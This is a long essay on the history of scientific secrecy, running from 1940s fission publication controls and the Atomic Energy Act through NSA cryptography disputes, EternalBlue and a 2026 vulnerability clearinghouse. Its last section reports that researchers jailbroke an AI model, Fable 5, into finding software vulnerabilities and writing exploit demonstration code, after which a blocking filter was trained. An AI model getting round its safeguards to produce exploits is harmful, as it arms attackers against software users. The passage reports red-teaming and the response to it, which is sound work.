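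According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson failed to see the connection between their work on new elements and the problem of fission. Physicists interested in fission protested, some from as far away as Britain, and their protest helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. The episode also exposed a weakness in everything Szilard had tried since 1935. An agreement to withhold dangerous results works only if people recognise which results are dangerous, so McMillan and Abelson could have signed one in good faith and still sent in their letter.

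### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had become concerned about secrecy through long conversations with Szilard and Wigner. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat on a committee of its research arm, the National Research Council. There he proposed that physicists should review uranium papers before publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Some members were doubtful. In *Gregory Breit*, a telephone interview with Weart (1975), Breit said that one of them, Lee DuBridge, later admitted to him that he had been wrong.

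The Council set up a general committee under Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, to oversee publication in every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium and, by his own account, described its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. The other members were Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. Szilard had asked Urey in May to try to set up such a committee, but he did not get a seat on this one, and Breit recalled some prejudice against him.

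Breit wrote to journal editors without waiting for instructions. Under the procedure Smyth describes, an editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it by post to the whole subcommittee for comment, then told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee cleared some papers as innocuous and held others.

It is less clear how much discretion editors had over what to send. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* says journals agreed to submit all papers on uranium, whereas Smyth mentions only doubtful cases. If editors had to send only doubtful cases, one who saw nothing wrong with the letter from Berkeley would not have sent it to Breit.

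Breit also planned to send sensitive papers to a limited number of people working on the subject, so that some of those who needed a withheld result could still read it. He chose recipients he personally trusted, without official clearance, and this caused some friction. For example, someone in a high position feared that the physicist Hans Bethe was unreliable, which gave Breit a good deal of trouble.

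Authors who withheld papers got a promise in return. Breit said he expected to publish the papers eventually, in a book or some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard's 1939 scheme had also offered to protect priority, but Breit's promise came from a committee of the National Academy.

### Why physicists accepted it

Weart gives most of the credit to the war. German troops were chasing the remains of the French army when Breit sent his letters. The United States would not enter the war for another year and a half, but Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit he felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". He said he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

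Besides the war, who asked for secrecy also mattered. In the spring, with Europe already at war, Fermi refused to withhold the carbon value until Pegram asked him to. Joliot's team had doubted the 1939 pact partly because of who was promoting it. The 1940 request came from a committee that included Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, and Briggs, the chairman of the President's uranium committee, so nobody could mistake it for one man's private campaign. Weart says the physicists ran the system with no government participation. That is true in that nobody could compel an author, but Briggs also directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government agency.

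Controlling publication through the journals probably mattered as much as who sponsored the plan. The organisers of the 1939 plan had to find and persuade each laboratory, while Breit's plan needed only the cooperation of the editors, who received papers even from authors who knew nothing about the secrecy. An editor could therefore stop a paper from someone like McMillan or Abelson, who would have seen no reason to withhold it. Within a year, 237 journals had agreed to cooperate with the Academy.

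The arrangement also required less of its members than the pact had. It covered one country, at a time when most other countries with strong nuclear physics were at war and their physicists had already stopped publishing on the subject. If Joliot had still been publishing in 1940, American physicists probably would not have cooperated for long.

### What was held and when it appeared

The best figure for the number of withheld papers comes from Tate. On 5 March 1946 he sent Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Many of them appeared in the journal's April issue. Eighteen is best read as a minimum because the list covers only one journal. It may not be complete even for that journal,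 since Tate was still corresponding with Szilard about the reactor paper after the April issue went to press.

Smyth explains that most American physicists soon moved to war work, and the committee then received almost no papers. Its decisions mattered mainly in 1940 and 1941. After that, American journals had little fission research to print because hardly anyone was doing it outside secret projects.

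In its April 1946 issue, the journal published letters it had received in early 1941, in which Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and others reported the discovery of plutonium. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) quotes the journal's footnote that the letter "was voluntarily withheld" until the end of the war. In this case, the scientists received the credit they had been promised. The letters carried their original dates, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

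Nobody had worked out how the secrecy would end, which had also been true of the 1939 pact. As a result, Tate was unsure in 1946 whose permission he needed to publish the papers. He thought they contained nothing that the official history had not already indicated, and the authors wanted them published. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and advised Tate to check. Tate wrote to Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification. Tolman replied on 4 April that authors and editors had no legal obligation to ask anyone, but he advised Tate to ask anyway because something in the papers might conflict with the Espionage Act.

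Szilard fared worse than Seaborg. He had held back his paper on his own initiative in February 1940. After studying the Army's declassification guide, which was itself secret, he concluded that nothing in the paper needed to stay secret. The *Physical Review* would not take his revised version but offered to print the original. The Army then asked him to hold off, citing, among other things, objections from the US Patent Office that he said he did not understand. The paper was still unpublished in August 1946.

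### Did the secrecy keep German physicists from graphite?

Weart makes the largest claim for the secrecy, suggesting that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs a substantial share of neutrons. They gave up graphite as a moderator and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

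This idea is usually traced to an experiment by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg in January 1941. They put a graphite sphere about a metre across into a tank of water and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. They got a cross section of 6.4 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, more than twice Fermi's value.

Impurities could easily produce a gap of that size. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms roughly double the absorption. In the usual account, Bothe and Jensen failed to notice that their graphite contained boron, and air gaps between the bricks made the result worse. Someone who had seen Fermi's lower number might have looked for the cause.

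A parallel case in England gives this some support. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped there from France, also overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbs, probably because their graphite was impure. They were in contact with the British uranium project, so their result could eventually be compared with Fermi's, while Bothe had nothing to compare his with.

Patrick Park and colleagues dispute the usual account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024). They argue that Bothe, though wrong about carbon, was right that his graphite was impractical as a moderator, because the graphite, made by Siemens, contained more boron than any that Fermi tested. They also find that American and German physicists used an incorrect figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which makes all the wartime measurements of absorption unreliable, including Fermi's.

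According to a summary of their study by the journal's publisher, EPJ, Fermi got equally discouraging results in January 1941, the same month as Bothe. Graphite became workable in the United States because a supply of petroleum coke with exceptionally little boron turned up in Pennsylvania later that year. The Americans therefore probably did not know in spring 1940 that graphite would work. Still, Smyth reports that by June 1940 the Columbia group had concluded that graphite and uranium were probably the easiest route to a chain reaction. The early value most likely gave them a reason to keep looking for better graphite when later tests went badly. Bothe had no such reason, and publishing the value might have given him one, even if it was less accurate than Fermi believed.

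But at least one German physicist worked out the problem without Fermi's help. In 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, who had joined Joos in alerting the German government to fission in 1939, studied boron and cadmium impurities in carbon and found that they could account for the poor results. Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, was then directing much of the uranium research. According to the historian Mark Walker and others, it learned of Hanle's finding but judged that pure enough carbon would cost too much, and preferred heavy water, which a plant in occupied Norway already made.

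If this account is right, the Germans had most of what they could have learned from Fermi's number, and secrecy explains much less of their choice, though still some of it. A published American measurement would have carried more weight than a report by one German physicist, and might have persuaded officials that pure graphite was worth its price. The Germans would still have had to make it. The Americans didn't find a suitable raw material until later in 1941, and German industry had no obvious equivalent of the Pennsylvania coke.

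A working graphite reactor would also have been a long way from a bomb. Germany would still have had to decide to build a weapon, extract plutonium on an industrial scale and design the bomb, all during the war. In *The German Uranium Project*, Bethe (2000) argues that the German physicists were trying to generate electric power. His evidence is partly that Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, did not know in 1945 how to calculate how much uranium a bomb needs.

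Withholding the carbon value may well have deprived German physicists of a useful check and made it easier for their army to dismiss graphite. The evidence does not show that it prevented Germany from building a reactor, let alone a bomb. The people who withheld the value could not have known any of this in 1940, but given what they did know, the decision was sensible and required little sacrifice.

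The case for withholding the plutonium papers is similar. Ball thinks withholding them may have been overcautious, because plutonium was the obvious next thing to look for once McMillan and Abelson had published. Smyth gives some evidence for this, reporting that by December 1940 the British physicist John Cockcroft was suggesting in a letter to a colleague in Washington that someone investigate plutonium. The committee had kept Turner's paper out of print, but the idea had occurred to physicists in another country within about six months.

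### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They reported this to the *Physical Review* that June, and no American physicist responded in print. Herbert York, an American physicist who later worked on nuclear weapons, counted this lack of response among the things that convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had a secret project.

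By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He came across recent foreign journals and looked for papers on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that physicists there must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme. The Nuclear Museum records that he also wrote to Kurchatov that year.

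The Americans had made little effort to hide what Flerov noticed. TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, that atomic research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the magazine's *Science Hush-Hushed* called the shortage of scientific news the biggest scientific news of the year and reported that nearly three out of four physicists were working on military problems.

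Breit's committee could hardly have prevented this. It could pass harmless papers to keep the journals looking normal, and it did let some through, but it could not supply papers by people who had stopped doing open research. Reviewing every field of military interest gave some cover, since a general silence does not point to uranium in particular. It was not enough to mislead a specialist like Flerov, who knew how many fission papers there ought to have been. (Software makers have a similar difficulty, because releasing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was.)

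But the Soviet government had better sources. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. That was months before Flerov's letter. On 28 September 1942, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography published for his birthday, says that Flerov was recalled from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letter may have helped to persuade officials who already had the spies' reports, but nobody can separate its influence from theirs.

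Published papers had also given Soviet scientists a reason to press for a bomb before anyone remarked that other papers were missing. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar about using atomic energy for war. He based his argument that a chain reaction was possible on recent research, most of it published abroad (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

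German physicists seem to have inferred less from the silence than Flerov did. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, when news of Hiroshima arrived. Heisenberg suspected a bluff. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said that if the Americans really had a bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret". Wellerstein cautions in *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013) that these remarks do not settle what Germany as a whole knew, because not everyone joined in the conversation and the German project shared information badly. But the news surprised Hahn and Heisenberg even though they could have noticed the missing papers as easily as Flerov did.

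## How governments forbid publication or keep findings for themselves

In 1940 an American physicist could ignore Breit's committee and publish anyway, but by 1946 he could go to prison for it, because the US government had made a whole class of nuclear information secret by law. In the 1970s the government pressed academic cryptographers to let it read their papers before publication. It has also kept software flaws secret so that its intelligence agencies could use them.

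### The Smyth Report

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, began planning what to publish more than a year before the United States used the bomb. In 1944 he had the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth start writing the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The Army released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves expected many questions, and without guidance the many people who had worked on parts of the project would have had to guess what they could now discuss. They could discuss anything in Smyth's book, but Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

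Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, used written rules to decide what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists, and it had to give a rival little extra help. It met the second condition if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it once they knew that the bomb worked, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if about fifteen scientists could discover it in a college laboratory within a year. A censor who applies rules like these has to estimate how much work publication would save someone else, and can't simply ban whatever sounds dangerous.

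Much of the physics was easily cleared for publication because it had appeared in journals before 1940, but most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering was not. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that this is partly why the public came to think of the atomic bomb as the work of physicists, when most of the effort was industrial.

Soviet publishers soon printed a Russian translation. Readers could learn from the book which approaches had succeeded, but Soviet spies had already supplied much more detail, so the leaders of the Soviet project probably learned little from it. It may have been more useful to scientists who were not allowed to see the spies' reports, because the leaders could give them the book instead.

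One late change shows how hard it is to make a fact secret again after publication. The August version included a sentence saying that fission products could "poison" a reactor. The edition that Princeton University Press published that autumn omitted the sentence, but the Russian edition included it, so the translators had evidently compared the two versions. Anyone who did the same could see which fact the Americans regretted releasing.

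### Secret from birth

Groves had used wartime powers to decide what could be released. Congress replaced those powers with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission had decided it could safely release.

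Information can normally be shared freely until an official classifies it, but under the Act, restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until an official releases it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". Read literally, the Act applies even to a physicist who has never worked for the government or seen a classified page, so she may not be free to publish what she works out about bomb design on her own. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. The maximum penalty was death for someone who intended the harm.

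The Act also committed the government to encouraging the spread of scientific information, on the grounds that progress depends on free criticism. The Commission had to serve both aims, and it released a good deal of information over the following years, especially after Congress revised the law in 1954 to let private companies build reactors.

It is hard to say how much the Act slowed anyone down. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but its spies had obtained the most valuable information before the Act existed. The Act clearly hurt Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, by cutting its government off from the results. Britain built its own bomb anyway and tested it in October 1952.

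### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s four countries had the bomb, and American officials wanted to know how hard it would be for the next, or "Nth", country to build one. To find out, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab in Livermore, California, in 1964 asked recent physics PhDs who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb using only published sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

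The team aimed to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield. They could use libraries and computers but no classified information. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced weapon designers worked out what the result would have been. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the team's own notes were secret as soon as they wrote them.

They finished after about two and a half years and roughly three person-years of work. The laboratory never built the device, but its experts judged the design credible. Dobson and Selden later said they had been told it would have exploded with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

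The experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s secrecy about basic design was no longer a serious obstacle for a country with a few good physicists. It does not show that such a country could easily have built a bomb, because the team did not have to manufacture or test anything, or obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which had taken most of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. The team also knew, as no physicist did in 1939, that a bomb could be built. And they drew on twenty years of official releases, beginning with Smyth's book, so the result doesn't show how much secrecy had achieved earlier. On this reading, governments should put more effort into guarding plutonium and enriched uranium than into guarding design ideas.

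### The *Progressive* case

The strictest reading of the Act has had one serious test, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had little scientific training and no access to classified documents. He drew on encyclopedias, other published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons and did little to stop other countries from building them.

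The magazine sent a copy for an accuracy check to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers over information. The Department asked the magazine to remove about a fifth of the text. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

The government argued that the article contained restricted data regardless of where Morland had found it, and that combining scattered public facts could produce a secret. The magazine replied that the First Amendment protects a journalist who draws conclusions from public material. It also relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

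Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate policy. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which no statute had let the government suppress by injunction. His main argument was that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage a cherished right, while wrongly ruling against the government might help to bring about a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights.

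Szilard had made a similar argument to Fermi in 1939. This reasoning is weak unless someone also estimates the chance of catastrophe, because a judge who compares only the sizes of the two mistakes will side with the government in any case that involves a large enough bomb. Scientists on both sides gave evidence about how much the article would help, but Morland and the editors could not read part of the evidence against them because they had refused security clearances.

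The case collapsed because other people found the same information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping the magazine, found weapons reports that officials had mistakenly put on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in weapons, wrote to a senator with his own account of the bomb and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

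The government had delayed one magazine article for six months and made hydrogen-bomb design a national news story. Its lawsuit also showed readers that Morland had got something important right, which few of them could have judged for themselves. No appeal court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's idea secret from the moment they have it, so the law remains in force. Nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen bomb because of the article.

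### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1975 to 1981

No such law covered cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, did almost all the serious research in the field until the 1970s. That changed when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A group at MIT soon followed with a practical system. If foreign governments adopted strong codes, the NSA could read less of their traffic.

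The NSA first tried to control the funding of cryptography research. From 1975, its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funded much academic research, that the NSA had authority over such grants. The Foundation's lawyers could find no such authority, but the Foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals. In 1980 the Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the MIT system's inventors, that it would not fund part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman had not asked the NSA for money and worried about the conditions it might attach.

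In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its members might break arms-export rules if they presented cryptographic papers at an international meeting. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the agency denied prompting the letter. Stanford's lawyers still advised that Hellman, who had tenure, should read his students' papers for them at a conference that October. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing would be unconstitutional.

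The government had firmer legal authority over patents. A 1951 law lets it order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and disobeying can bring up to two years in prison. In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. So did Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler with their own money. Both Davida and Nicolai went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that autumn.

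Szilard had asked for secrecy when he gave his patent to the Admiralty, but these inventors had expected to publish or sell their work. The government did not have to tell them what harm it feared.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then argued publicly that uncontrolled publication on codes endangered the country. He also raised the idea of giving the NSA powers like those the Energy Department had over nuclear data. At his request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members nominated mainly by scientific and academic societies. Hellman and Davida served on it.

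In February 1981, the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publishing them, and the agency would reply promptly and ask for changes if it saw a danger. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish, whatever the committee advised.

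Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research had done any harm, and that banks, companies and ordinary people increasingly needed good codes to protect their data. He also argued that cryptography overlaps with so much mathematics and computer science that the restraint would spread to both. He doubted that a scheme run by an agency with the NSA's powers would stay voluntary.

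Some authors submitted papers, but the scheme could not compel the others to do so, and it faded during the 1980s. Meanwhile, the field grew large enough to hold its own annual conference. Davida made the stronger case on the need for civilian codes, since the methods published in those years now protect most web traffic. Inman's fear is harder to assess because the NSA does not disclose which messages it failed to read.

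Breit's scheme had also been voluntary, but the war gave physicists a reason to comply, and journal editors supported the scheme. Most cryptographers did not share the NSA's fear, and the group let authors decide whether to submit their papers. As the reviewer, the NSA also had a clear interest in keeping civilian codes weak, whereas nobody on Breit's committee gained from keeping others ignorant about uranium.

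In January 1987, at the Army's request, the US Patent Office issued a secrecy order for an invention by three Israeli researchers. The invention was based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else about it. The government withdrew the order within days of learning that the researchers were not Americans and had already presented the work abroad.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

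When an intelligence agency finds a software vulnerability, it can report the flaw to the software's maker or use it to break into the computers of foreign governments and suspected terrorists. The US government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests of different agencies. The process dates from about 2010, but the White House did not publish its full rules until November 2017.

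Under those rules, an agency that finds a vulnerability that is neither public nor known to the maker reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five more to claim an interest. A review board then tries to agree on whether to disclose the flaw, and votes if it can't. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw is supposed to tell the maker within seven working days where possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it has to reconsider within a year.

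The board weighs how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage that would do, and whether users would actually install a patch. Against this it sets the value of the flaw for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same results another way. It also considers what would happen to relations with companies and allies if they learned that the government had known. The core of the calculation is roughly this:

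keep the flaw if: value of using it > (chance that someone else gets it) × (harm they would do)

The board publishes no such calculation, and officials would have to guess every number in it. An agency may also be unable to submit a flaw to the process if it has promised a foreign partner or a private seller not to disclose it.

The US government has published few figures on how many vulnerabilities it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that had passed through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The percentage is also a poor measure, since one undisclosed flaw in Windows can matter more than a hundred disclosed ones in obscure programs. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal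 year, including ten that it had kept secret after an earlier review, which is some evidence that the review board reconsiders its decisions. But the government did not publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses.

### EternalBlue

The best-documented failure concerns a vulnerability in Windows file sharing. The NSA wrote an exploit for it, which became known as EternalBlue. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years and got extraordinary intelligence from it. They also said that some officials had worried about how dangerous the tool would be if it leaked, and had discussed telling Microsoft. The government has published no record of the review board considering the vulnerability.

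In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine, scrambling files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts and forced staff to cancel thousands of appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

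Slow patching clearly caused part of the damage. Most of the infected machines could already have been patched, and many would have stayed unpatched even if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012. But earlier disclosure would have given hospitals years instead of two months to install the patch. The attackers would also have had to write their own exploit, whereas in 2017 they could use one that professionals had built and tested.

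### The case for keeping flaws, and the reply

In April 2014, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some software flaws secret. He agreed that a huge stockpile would leave Americans exposed, but argued that a government disclosing every flaw would give up intelligence on terrorists and on attacks against its own networks. Other governments would not follow its example. Reporting one flaw does not make a target secure, because software has many, but it may end access that took an agency years to arrange. If nobody else is likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret adds little risk for the public.

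Much of that last point depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw, which researchers have tried to measure. Those measurements leave out the risk of theft. The attackers who used EternalBlue had it because somebody stole it from the agency that was keeping it. When officials estimate the chance that someone else will get a flaw, they have to include the chance that their own agency will lose it, and an agency is poorly placed to judge its own security.

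Keeping a flaw secret can also harm people who gain nothing from the secrecy. The NSA gathered intelligence with EternalBlue, and English hospitals had to cancel appointments after attackers used it in WannaCry. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments can speak for American companies and infrastructure on the US board that decides whether to disclose such flaws, but nobody on it represents hospitals in other countries.

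An agency may still have good reason to keep some flaws secret. If only a hostile military uses the affected system, a leak endangers few bystanders. The case for secrecy is much weaker when hundreds of millions of people run the software, especially if attackers can use the flaw to spread a program automatically. Both conditions applied to the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The NSA has sometimes disclosed flaws instead. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and let the company credit it publicly.

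### Gold Eagle

By 2026, AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than people could check and repair them. The AI company Anthropic gave vetted defenders its strongest models through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, reported that the programme's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, among other measures, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for such findings. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that the Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and, through the director of the NSA, the Secretary of War.

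The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and said that it was already taking in reports. It is meant to stop different organisations from scanning the same code, confirm which reported flaws are real and tell defenders which to fix first. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens AI-assisted reports at CISA, removes duplicates and turns qualifying reports into cases in VINCE, the platform that CISA already used to coordinate disclosure between finders and makers. People with ordinary reports are supposed to keep using VINCE directly.

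Companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily, and it can't order a maker to fix anything. That may limit what it can achieve, because too few people are available to repair flaws, and sorting reports doesn't produce patches. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

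A clearinghouse also collects unrepaired flaws in one place, which makes it a target for theft, as the NSA's collection was. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified at launch how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, while the law-firm guidance on Mondaq lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

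The Department of War's role matters because it includes the NSA. Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to get flaws fixed, and routing cases through VINCE is consistent with that. But the White House announcement does not mention the Equities Process or rule out using a flaw for intelligence before the software's maker has fixed it. A company deciding whether to report flaws to Gold Eagle might reasonably want a written assurance that they won't be used this way.

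Companies also worried about liability, because the 2015 law that protects them when they share information on cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Mondaq advised them to consider whether contracts could protect them if it lapsed. Gold Eagle was running by August, but the government had released no count of the flaws that makers had fixed because of it, which would show whether it works.

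### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The same executive order set out a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to AI models themselves up to 30 days before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used compulsory measures instead.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, went only to vetted defenders, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June, the company received a US government letter barring all foreign nationals from both versions, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security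 concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic first described these as minor flaws that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model Anthropic had tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order withheld very little from attackers, since they could have used those models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish an evaluation that could be used to check it.

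Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

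The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, it had done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of this power to restrict access to a model unprecedented.

Export rules are hard to apply to Fable because a user in another country receives the model's answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". A Fable user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department could reply that someone who asks enough questions can train an imitation on the answers. The essay argues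 against this reply because the rules don't count giving a foreigner a finished program in the United States as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct that code from the program. The department had also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

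On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the technical evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models could do the same things and whether the government had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. On 23 June a legal-technology company sued over the order.

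Commerce backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations, more than 100 of them by Bove's account. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access for its other partners.

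Anthropic made concessions in return. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. According to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. It also promised to take part in the new clearinghouse. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

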